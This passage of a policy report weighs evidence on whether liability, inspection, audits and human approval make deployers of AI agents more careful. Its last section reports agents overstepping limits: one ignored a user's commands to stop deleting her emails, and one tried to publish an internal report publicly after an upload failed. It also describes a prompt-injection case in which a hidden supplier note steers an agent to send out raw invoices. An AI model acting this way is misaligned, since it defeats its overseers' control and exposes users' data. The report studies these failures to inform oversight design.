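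However, the survey can't establish that approval boards are useless. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* observes that organisations often add approvals after stability problems. If so, boards will be more common at organisations with riskier systems. Suppose risky systems have a failure rate of 20% without a board and 15% with one, and ordinary systems have a failure rate of 15% either way. A survey comparing risky systems with boards to ordinary systems without them would find no difference, even though the boards prevented a quarter of the failures in the risky systems.

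DORA recommends replacing outside approval with review by a colleague on the same team, software that records who approved each change, and automated tests that catch faults early. It recommends extra scrutiny only for high-risk changes. A named person is still responsible for each approval, so DORA's evidence is a much stronger argument against approval by people too distant to understand a change than against accountability. Respondents with a clear approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group, which suggests that some of the delay comes from confusion about what the process requires.

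A committee that reviews an agent before launch looks quite like a change advisory board. The resemblance doesn't extend to a manager who approves individual purchases, because the manager sees one concrete action and may know the supplier. DORA's survey doesn't cover whether such managers catch errors.

### Why software releases lag behind code

There is little direct evidence on what slows the deployment of AI agents. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, summarized its April 2025 webinar on agents in *Is U.S. Policy Ready for Agentic AI?* (2025). The summary describes American deployment as "more cautious" than that of Chinese start-ups such as Manus, although the technology was available in both countries. It doesn't establish whether regulation, unreliable products or reluctant customers caused this caution.

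Better data exists on coding agents, and at first it seems to support the critics. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from one year earlier, who were less likely to be using the same tools privately. After developers had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, their commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and their releases by only 30%.

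It is tempting to blame approvals for the gap between 180% and 30%, but the study doesn't measure governance. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks, which include people reviewing AI-written code but also all the other work between writing code and launching a product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple version of their model shows what this implies:

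output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponents follow from the elasticity, and the equal weights are illustrative. If code and effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code with effort fixed raises output by about 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. This model would therefore produce a large gap between code and releases even without a compliance department.

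Autocomplete shows the same pattern. Adopting it raised lines of code by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%, although companies have little reason to add a special approval process for a tool that only suggests code while a developer types. The study's main data also comes from public code, and it doesn't cover enterprise and internal-only software, where formal approvals are presumably more common. The gap between code written and software released is therefore large even where governance is probably light.

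It is also unclear whether users are missing much. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps but no increase in their total use during the first three months after release. The share of new apps that failed to reach even a modest audience also rose. Either many of the extra apps are poor or users take time to find them, and the data are consistent with both explanations. If the apps are poor, releasing them faster would have benefited few people.

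### Liability and medical implants

Liability can stop people from building a product, even though it adds no step before launch. This happened with medical implants in the United States in the 1990s.

In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy after widespread problems with its products. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. Many suppliers of polymers and silicone then stopped selling to implant makers. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patenting of implants and other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, before and after the bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants, the subject of the lawsuits. Patenting of the remaining implants fell 36% relative to other devices. American firms' implant patenting also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which had better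 access to foreign suppliers. A general loss of confidence in implants therefore can't easily explain the decline.

In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from this liability as long as they didn't design or make the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. They don't subtract the value of any injuries the extra caution prevented.

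Implants were a small part of DuPont's market, so its own innovation didn't suffer, but it also had little reason to keep supplying them. A developer that sells one general-purpose model to thousands of businesses could be in the same position. If it earned $100,000 a year from firms that build purchasing agents for hospitals and expected $300,000 a year in claims, it would ban that use, even if the agents were worth $5 million to the hospitals. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen, since harms are hard to predict and many firms that build on others' technology are small enough to go bankrupt. But their result concerns who should bear liability, and it gives no reason to think that liability for the deployer would have the same effect.

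Liability doesn't usually reduce innovation. Galasso and Luo (2024) know of only two earlier large empirical studies, and both found that more liability went with more research spending or more patenting on average, probably because firms had a reason to invent safer products. Even lawsuits against the makers themselves seem to do limited damage. Galasso and Luo's study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was defending a major lawsuit, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to submit a new product in the same category to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). However, submissions recovered afterwards, other categories were unaffected, and the firms' patenting didn't slow.

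### Faster review of drugs and devices

Drug approval is an extreme case of the trade-off between speed and safety, because patients can die waiting for a good drug or from taking a bad one. If review could improve safety only by taking longer, faster approval should lead to more harm.

In 2012 Congress created the breakthrough therapy designation, which gives makers of promising drugs for serious conditions intensive advice from senior FDA staff. Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, compared these drugs with other drugs, and used similar drugs from before 2012 to estimate how the programme changed each group. The designation shortened clinical development by 23%, a saving they value at more than $5 million per drug in the final phase of trials alone. Patients who took the designated drugs were no more likely to have reported adverse events. Earlier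 studies of faster drug review disagreed about this, partly because many counted total adverse events without adjusting for how many people took the drug.

The FDA told companies earlier which trials would satisfy it, without lowering its standard of evidence for these drugs, and inexperienced companies benefited most. More money for reviewing can also reduce delay. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues found in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* that approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 months between 1991 and 2002, and attributed about two-thirds of the fall to laws under which drug companies pay fees to the FDA. So some of the delay that critics attribute to review comes from unclear requirements and too few reviewers. Fixing these problems wouldn't make every review worthwhile. Cutting the six weeks in the earlier example by 23% reduces the cost of delay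 to about $46,000, still more than the $40,000 the review saves in its first year.

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied a more drastic change, in which the FDA moved established types of medical device into a less regulated class. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence before sale, Class II devices need a lighter review, and firms selling Class I devices generally only have to register. Moving a type of device from Class III to Class II raised patent filings and product submissions by 140% to 315%, with the largest increases among smaller and less experienced firms. These results are better evidence than the GDPR figures for the claim that review costs fall hardest on small firms.

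Serious adverse events rose after these moves, but not by a statistically significant amount. They fell after moves from Class II to Class I. Rogers attributes this partly to liability. Firms that left Class II could no longer cite compliance with FDA requirements as a defense in court, so they had more reason to prevent injuries. The improvement was concentrated among larger firms, which couldn't escape large claims through bankruptcy.

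If Rogers is right, liability after the fact can sometimes replace permission beforehand, which could satisfy both critics of review and supporters of accountability. But Matthew Fiedler, discussing an earlier version of the study in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, described the adverse-event results for moves from Class III to Class II as mixed and somewhat noisy. He also noted that new devices in this group had been appearing at a rate of only 0.5 a year, so large percentage increases can mean few products.

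The bigger problem with applying this to AI agents is that Rogers studied mature devices. Manufacturers have understood for decades how a soft contact lens can injure people, for example. Rogers finds that easing review while people are still discovering how a device fails can raise risk. An agent with a new model and access to new tools is closer to that early stage, although a simple agent that reorders paper from one supplier may already be past it.

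### Whether accountability speeds adoption

Supporters of accountability reply that governance can bring agents into use sooner, because buyers and insurers are reluctant to take on risks they can't assess. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier* (2025) claims that well-calibrated governance can support adoption over time. Senator Warner's office (2026) promotes his draft AI AGENT Act partly as a way to help start-ups compete with the biggest technology companies, and argues that consumers' choice of agents must come with protections for privacy, security and reliability.

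Under some conditions, an audit can persuade a buyer to deploy an agent it would otherwise have avoided. Suppose half the agents on sale would earn a buyer $100,000 and the other half would cost it $120,000, and the buyer can't tell them apart. It would lose $10,000 on average, so it buys nothing. If a trustworthy audit identifies the good agents, the buyer will pay for them, creating a market that didn't exist before. But if only a fifth of the agents are bad, the average purchase earns $56,000, so the buyer would go ahead without an audit, though an audit would still help it avoid the bad ones.

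Most figures supporting this claim come from companies that sell governance software. Even an unbiased survey would be unlikely to prove it, because companies with many agents have more reason to buy such software. A correlation between agent use and governance therefore wouldn't show which came first.

The best independent evidence again comes from medicine, and it is mixed. Galasso and Luo cite research by Grennan and Town on coronary stents, the small tubes that hold heart arteries open, which found that stricter quality requirements encouraged adoption by easing doubts about quality. Rogers's results for established devices point the other way. When the FDA relaxed its review from Class III to Class II, the number of new firms entering rose by 600%, which would be unlikely if buyers had depended on the stricter review.

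These findings are compatible if outside review helps adoption mainly when buyers can't judge quality for themselves. A short trial can show a company whether a purchasing agent picks sensible suppliers, but it reveals little about rare disasters. If an agent makes a ruinous error once in 10,000 runs, a trial of 500 runs has about a 95% chance of showing none. The case for independent assurance is therefore strongest for agents whose failures are rare and severe, which are also the agents for which the earlier calculation most favored review.

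Assurance speeds adoption only if customers trust it enough to do less checking of their own. A six-week audit gets the agent to a customer two weeks sooner if it cuts eight weeks from the customer's own checks, but six weeks later if the customer repeats all the same checks.

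## Whether liability, inspection and disclosure make organisations more careful

The incentive model described earlier assumes that organisations take more care when they expect to pay for failures. Nobody has properly tested this on companies that run AI agents. Researchers in other fields have come much closer, because factories, roads and hospitals have decades of injury and death records, and in a few cases a lottery or an odd legal rule determined who faced an inspection or a lawsuit.

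Studies from these fields can show whether and under what conditions organisations respond to accountability, but the percentages they report can't be applied to purchasing agents.

### Random safety inspections

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator inspected randomly chosen firms in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms from the same industries and regions.

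| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | −9.4% | −17.7% to −2.1% |
| Cost of injuries | −26% | −51.3% to −8.3% |
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The evidence against job losses is fairly good, since the interval excludes a fall in employment of more than 0.5%. The evidence on sales is much weaker, because the study could have missed an 8% fall caused by inspections.

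Levine (2012) explained to a House subcommittee why the random choice matters. Inspectors often visit a workplace because it has just had an accident, and injuries usually fall after a spike whether or not anyone inspects. Similarly, if a company hires an auditor the month after its AI purchasing agent mistakenly orders 4,000 boxes of toner, the next month will probably go better even if the auditor has no effect.

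Voluntary schemes have a similar problem. Members of a voluntary safety programme run by OSHA, the federal regulator, have far fewer injuries than their industries' averages, but a firm needs a below-average injury rate to join. Levine imagines 100 average firms adopting the programme's methods and supposes that the methods have no effect. Some firms would still have fewer injuries by luck, and only those could become members. Similarly, a certificate for AI agents that went only to companies with few incidents would look effective even if it prevented none.

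The researchers also used workers' compensation claims rather than the injury logs that firms must keep, because inspectors often tell firms to keep fuller logs. In the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. A company that becomes accountable for its agent's failures may likewise record more failures even as the actual number falls.

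The study's main weakness is its comparison group. The researchers didn't know which firms had been in the regulator's lottery but weren't selected, so they had to find similar firms themselves. The US Department of Labor's review therefore treats the study as well-conducted but nonexperimental and rates its causal evidence as moderate, which means Levine's comparison with a clinical trial was too generous.

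The same researchers later studied a real lottery, which OSHA had used to choose workplaces to inspect from those with two to four times the average injury rate. The study included 13,251 of these workplaces. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, the chosen workplaces had 3% fewer injuries that kept someone off work. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. The 3% understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA inspected only about 80% of the workplaces it chose and inspected 24% of the others within the next three years. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that an OSHA inspection prevents 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.

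The funder's more cautious estimate is that each inspection prevented 0.8 injuries over about four years. Each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or about $4,250 per injury prevented, excluding anything the employer spent on safety.

Penalties may account for much of the effect. A briefing from the Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research organisation, cites a 2007 review that found strong evidence that citations and penalties reduce injuries. According to the briefing, employers may bear no more than 10% to 15% of the true cost of injuries, so outside pressure could add a lot to their incentive to prevent them.

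None of these estimates includes the effect of knowing that an inspector might come. Firms that were not randomly selected could still expect to be inspected later, and some presumably took precautions because of it. The studies measure the effect of adding one more inspection to an existing system of accountability, which may be very different from the effect of the first inspections of AI agents.

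### Auditors in Gujarat

The value of an inspection depends on how accurately the inspector reports. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and send the results to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 of these plants and found the audits nearly useless.

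Auditors working under the usual rules reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for one common air pollutant. When independent engineers measured the same pollutant at the same places, 59% of their readings exceeded the limit. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors probably invented some of their numbers.

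The researchers changed the rules for a randomly chosen half of the plants:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the cost of the work.
- Engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
- From the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the reform didn't just attract more honest auditors.

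In response, the plants cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. This makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. It had also used those penalties, cutting off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment.

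The estimated fall in pollution depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. If the top 1% of readings are capped, the estimate drops to 0.11 standard deviations. The plants also received all the changes as one package, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The bonuses may have, since reported pollution jumped at these plants just when accuracy began to affect pay.

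Simply checking more often achieved much less. In a second experiment in Gujarat, which overlapped with the first, the regulator doubled inspections at some plants and chose the extra visits at random, which is a good way to measure their effect. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found that these plants complied only slightly more, and estimate that inspections the regulator targeted itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Johnson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about OSHA, which they think could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better.

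A developer that chooses and pays the firm evaluating its agent is in the same position as a Gujarat factory that chose and paid its auditor under the old rules. The evaluator wants to be hired again next year, and finding no failures makes that more likely. A low price may be a warning sign here too. If finding a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs takes $50,000 of testing, an evaluator who charges $5,000 isn't doing enough testing to find it.

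### Car crashes and military hospitals

Liability can work without inspectors, because people who are harmed have a reason to report it. Two American studies of laws that removed liability reach opposite conclusions about whether people were hurt as a result.

Under no-fault car insurance, people injured in a crash claim from their own insurer and have less scope to sue the driver who caused it. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) compares US states between 1970 and 1998, when many adopted no-fault laws, and estimates that the reduction in liability raised traffic deaths by about 6%. NBER's summary of the research, *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, suggests that drivers may go slightly faster, buy an old car without airbags, or drive more often and further. More driving leads to more deaths even if people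 take the same care on each trip.

The main weakness is that states chose whether to adopt no-fault laws. A state that adopted one might also have changed in other ways that affected road deaths, and statistical adjustments can't fully rule this out.

Active-duty members of the US armed forces can't sue over negligent care in military hospitals, but their family members can, and any patient can sue a civilian hospital. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2018) uses closures of base hospitals to study the effect of this immunity. The closures allow a cleaner comparison because they forced patients to go elsewhere for reasons unrelated to their health. The paper estimates that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on inpatient care by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

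Frakes and Gruber describe this evidence as suggestive. A finding of no measurable harm also does not rule out rare harm. If immunity raised serious errors from 10 to 11 per 10,000 patients, a study could easily miss the increase. Active-duty patients are also fitter than most hospital patients, so they may survive more mistakes.

The two results may differ because drivers and doctors can avoid lawsuits in different ways. A driver's best way to avoid paying damages is to avoid hitting anyone, for example by slowing down. A doctor can order a scan that will almost certainly show nothing, because it would look diligent in court. An interview about the study, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, attributes much of the saving to fewer diagnostic tests. Doctors don't pay for the scans, so excessive caution costs them little. They also have strong reasons besides lawsuits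 to avoid harming patients, and those reasons remain when liability is removed.

Deployers of AI agents can take precautions that prevent failures or precautions that mainly help them in court. A company that removes its purchasing agent's access to the contracts system will sign fewer bad contracts and face fewer claims over them. If it instead requires a second signature from someone who has no time to review the contract, it will have a document to show in court but sign about as many bad contracts as before. Liability encourages whichever precaution courts reward, so it will prevent more failures if judges look at what a safeguard stopped than if they only check that the company had one.

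### Companies that cannot pay

Damages are a weak threat to a company without much money. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls parties judgment-proof when they can't fully pay what they legally owe. For a company with $300,000 in assets and no insurance, a $1 million judgment costs no more than a $300,000 one.

The safeguard in the earlier example cost $20,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $1 million loss from 5% to 1%. A fully liable company with only $300,000 would save 4% of $300,000, or $12,000 a year, so it wouldn't buy the safeguard. The company would need at least $500,000 for the safeguard to pay for itself. Doubling the damages wouldn't help, because the company couldn't pay the original amount.

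Shavell (2005) shows that parties with too few assets engage in harmful activities too often, as well as taking too little care. Suppose the company earns $25,000 a year from the agent and doesn't buy the safeguard. The agent causes $50,000 a year in expected harm, but the company expects to pay only $15,000 of it, so it keeps the agent running. The company shouldn't run the agent even with the safeguard, because the safeguard and the remaining harm would together cost $30,000 a year, more than the agent earns.

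Victims who don't sue weaken liability in the same way. If the company had $800,000 but only half of its victims would sue, the safeguard would save it $16,000, still too little. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists both this problem and inability to pay as reasons to regulate an activity directly. But officials often know less about a risk than the company does. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), concludes that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on one.

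Rogers's medical device results, described earlier, fit this theory because the safety improvement that followed greater exposure to lawsuits came mostly from larger firms. Liability is likely to do less to make small agent developers careful. A small developer that sells a purchasing agent to 200 companies could cause losses far beyond its assets in one afternoon if a bad update reached all of them.

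A government could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy insurance. An asset requirement would exclude some careful small firms along with the careless ones. Insurance would pay the victims, but it could also make developers less careful. Cohen and Dehejia found this effect among drivers, estimating that wider car insurance coverage led to more traffic deaths. An insurer could restore some of the incentive to be careful by charging less to cover an agent with tested safeguards, if it can tell which safeguards work.

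### Data breaches and bad publicity

Disclosure rules require companies to reveal failures but leave the response to others. Data breach laws are a natural place to look for evidence, because every US state now requires firms to tell people when someone may have obtained their data.

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used Federal Trade Commission data to compare identity theft across states as they adopted disclosure laws. The Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) reports the study's estimate that the laws reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1% from 2002 to 2009. This may be a substantial effect, since corporate breaches caused at most 30% of known identity thefts. If they caused 30%, a 6.1% overall reduction would mean that breach-related theft fell by about a fifth.

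The estimate isn't very stable, though. In *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, Schneier discusses an earlier version of the study, with data up to 2007, that found a reduction of only 2%. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) describes the effectiveness of these laws as still "far from settled". An average may also be the wrong thing to estimate. Kesari points out in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* that the laws differ in who can enforce them, whether firms must also tell regulators, and how likely harm must be before a firm has to tell anyone.

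A bigger problem with using this study as evidence that disclosure makes organisations careful is that identity theft could fall even if companies protected data no better than before. Romanosky and colleagues expected notified customers to protect themselves, for instance by watching their bank accounts. This kind of disclosure could still be useful for AI agents. A supplier who learns within an hour that an agent sent the wrong order can cancel it before loading the lorry, which makes the failure less severe but doesn't make the next one less likely.

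Workplace safety provides better evidence that publicity can change how organisations behave. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about facilities that broke safety rules, using a cutoff to decide which cases to publicise. Cases just above and just below a cutoff tend to be alike, so comparing them is reasonably fair. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) found that after a press release, other facilities complied better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement in compliance. Employers likely improved because they feared a costly reaction from their workers.

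Workers can respond to a press release by complaining, organising or leaving. Someone who gets a letter about a data breach may never have chosen to deal with the company, and often has no easy way to punish it. If an AI agent's failures became public, a business customer could switch to another agent, but a job applicant whom an employer's agent had wrongly rejected could do very little.

### Face analysis and hiring tools

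Publicity worked quite well without a law in the case of AI products that classify faces. It worked badly under a law covering AI tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. Neither case involves an agent.

In 2018, the Gender Shades audit publicly reported that face analysis products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ made many more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on other people. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the products again to see how the companies had responded. All three companies had released new versions within seven months, and the products' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from two companies that the original audit hadn't named. The error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.37% for Amazon's product and 22.50% for Kairos's.

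The companies named in the audit fixed a problem that two of their competitors still had. This evidence is encouraging but limited. The sample has five companies, and nobody measured Amazon or Kairos in the first round, so they may have been improving too. The named companies also knew roughly what the next test would look like, so they could have done well on it without fixing the product for everyone. Amazon and Kairos still did badly after such a public warning to the industry, whereas OSHA's press releases changed behaviour at facilities they didn't mention.

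Unlike the Gujarat auditors, the auditors here were independent. They chose which products to test, and the companies weren't their clients. They could work this way because anyone could send photographs to the products and check the answers. An outsider can't test a purchasing agent that runs inside a company and has access to its accounts in the same way.

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. Under the law, employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls this the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, and notes that the audits only cover differences by race and gender.

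The results so far are poor. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and checked compliance. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics* reports that the city found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same group.

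If all 17 were real violations and the city's one was among them, an employer that broke the law had about a 6% chance of being caught even after the city checked it. At those odds, an employer that cared only about money would comply if the penalty was at least 17 times the cost of complying, or $170,000 for a $10,000 audit, but not if it was lower. The city has since promised more active enforcement, and DLA Piper warns employers to prepare for it, so compliance may improve.

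Even with better enforcement, it would be unclear whether the audits reduce bias. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules largely leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may also leave out some historical data, such as data from a particular period, as long as the omission is disclosed. The employer arranges the audit, so a lenient auditor has the same commercial advantage as in Gujarat. The case is good evidence that a rule gets little compliance when violations go undetected, but it provides almost no evidence of what the audits would achieve if every employer did them.

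### Conditions that worked, and whether AI agents meet them

Accountability reduced harm in these fields when someone was likely to discover a violation, when the person checking had no reason to hide it, and when the party facing the consequences had the money to pay and a practical way to prevent the harm. The Gujarat reform is the clearest example, because the same auditors and regulator had achieved little before the checking became independent. These conditions seem to matter together, because an honest audit does not deter a company that is already bankrupt, and a large fine does not deter a violation that nobody will find.

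For AI agents, the chance of detection depends mostly on who is harmed. A deployer will usually notice its own losses, and a supplier who receives forty wrong orders will notice and know whom to complain to. But a customer may never learn that an agent quoted them an unfairly high price. Model developers are further from the harm and mostly find out when a deployer tells them. Agents also have no equivalent of workers' compensation claims, which would give investigators a record made for another purpose and outside the control of both developer and deployer.

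Independent checking is the condition that developers currently meet least well. Most of the leading agents in the index that Huang cites had no third-party testing, and a developer that does commission a test can usually choose the tester. Laws that require audits of AI developers could change this, but the Gujarat results suggest that their effect would depend heavily on who selects and pays the auditor. Deployers are in a somewhat better position, because a large company's internal auditors don't depend on the purchasing department for their jobs.

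Large deployers are the most promising targets for liability. They can pay for most failures, and they can easily lower a spending limit or remove a permission. Large model developers can pay too, and only they can retrain the model, but they can't see what access each customer gives the model. A start-up that builds an agent on another company's model often has the most control over the agent's design and the least money, and Shavell's theory predicts that a firm in that position will take too little care. A small shop that buys the agent has little money and little control.

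If this is right, liability would reduce failures most where a large company's agent harms outsiders who can recognise the harm and prove its source. It would do much less about unnoticed harm or harm caused by the agents of small, uninsured firms. The effect could be larger than the single-digit reductions in the inspection studies, because many companies using agents probably still lack cheap safeguards comparable to those factories adopted decades ago. It could also be smaller, because nobody yet knows how to stop a language model from occasionally misreading a catalogue, whereas a factory owner knows how to put a guard on a saw.

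Agents also change faster than factories. Levine and colleagues found that the fall in injuries lasted at least five years after an inspection, which is plausible when a firm installs a guard that stays in place. A deployer may replace its agent's model several times a year. An audit of the old model is then weak evidence about the new one, so any lasting benefit has to come from changes in how the company sets permissions and reviews its agents' actions.

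## Whether human approval stops agent errors

Many deployers rely on a person to catch an agent's mistakes before they cause a loss. That person may be an approver, who decides whether each action can go ahead; a monitor, who watches the agent work and interrupts it if something looks wrong; or an owner, who answers for the results, including those of actions she never saw. Companies often give all three jobs to one employee, but different people can do them. For example, a clerk could approve purchase orders while the head of purchasing answers for the results.

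Software developers, who have the most experience with agents, combine approval with other kinds of oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that they restrict an agent before it starts, plan the work with it and review the result afterwards.

### Seeing, recognising and stopping an error

An approval prevents a failure only if the approver sees the bad action, recognises that it is bad and can still stop it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) makes a similar point, that oversight brings benefits only if people can find unwanted behaviour and react to it effectively. The chance that all of this happens is a product:

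chance of stopping an error = chance of seeing it × chance of recognising it once seen × chance of stopping it once recognised

A manager who looks properly at 90% of orders, recognises half of the bad ones she looks at and stops 90% of the ones she recognises will stop about 40% of bad orders. If the company makes the cancel button always work, she will stop 45%. If it instead helps her recognise 90% of the bad orders she looks at, she will stop about 73%.

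Human approval stops an error only if the person sees the problem, recognises it and can stop the agent, and any of the three can fail. The researcher whose OpenClaw agent deleted her emails saw and recognised the problem, but her commands to stop had no effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, raises the problem that an agent can respond to a refusal by finding another way to do the same thing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an agent used inside the company worked around an obstacle. After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but a runtime guard blocked it.

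### Approval as a habit

For a long time, Claude Code asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to the company's 2026 data. The newsletter Resilient Cyber quotes an earlier figure of 93%.

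Careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If 1% of an agent's actions are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which is a better reason to suspect carelessness because it suggests that they read plans more closely than commands. But people can reject a plan because they would prefer a different one, so the rates for plans and commands don't measure the same thing.

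To measure attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, which Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands.

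A company ran this study in support of its own product. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so developers protecting their own files might do better. However, the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even though they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. About 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose which mode to work in. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual sessions may contain riskier work.

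Many people respond to constant prompts by switching them off, which removes any chance of seeing an error. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. These reports aren't a random sample of agent use, so they can't show how often switching off prompts leads to a loss.

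### Recognising a bad action

Even an attentive approver may lack the information she needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so an approval prompt that describes only the last step gives the approver no reason to refuse.

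Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and asked each of them to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
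| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the same facts better may also have helped, but that difference could be due to chance. Better organisation made little difference to violations that depended on several linked steps, where both fuller screens let through 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

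The researchers didn't preregister their analysis. Half of the requests were unsafe, whereas in real use the share would be tiny. People probably check more carefully when half of the requests they see are unsafe, so a real approver could easily miss more than these volunteers did.

People without technical backgrounds also approve many actions they didn't ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who reviewed every action individually blocked about 60% of these 7. Those who first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked about 40%. The rule-writers could have forbidden such actions, but they set 81% of their rules to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the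 unrequested actions they were asked about.

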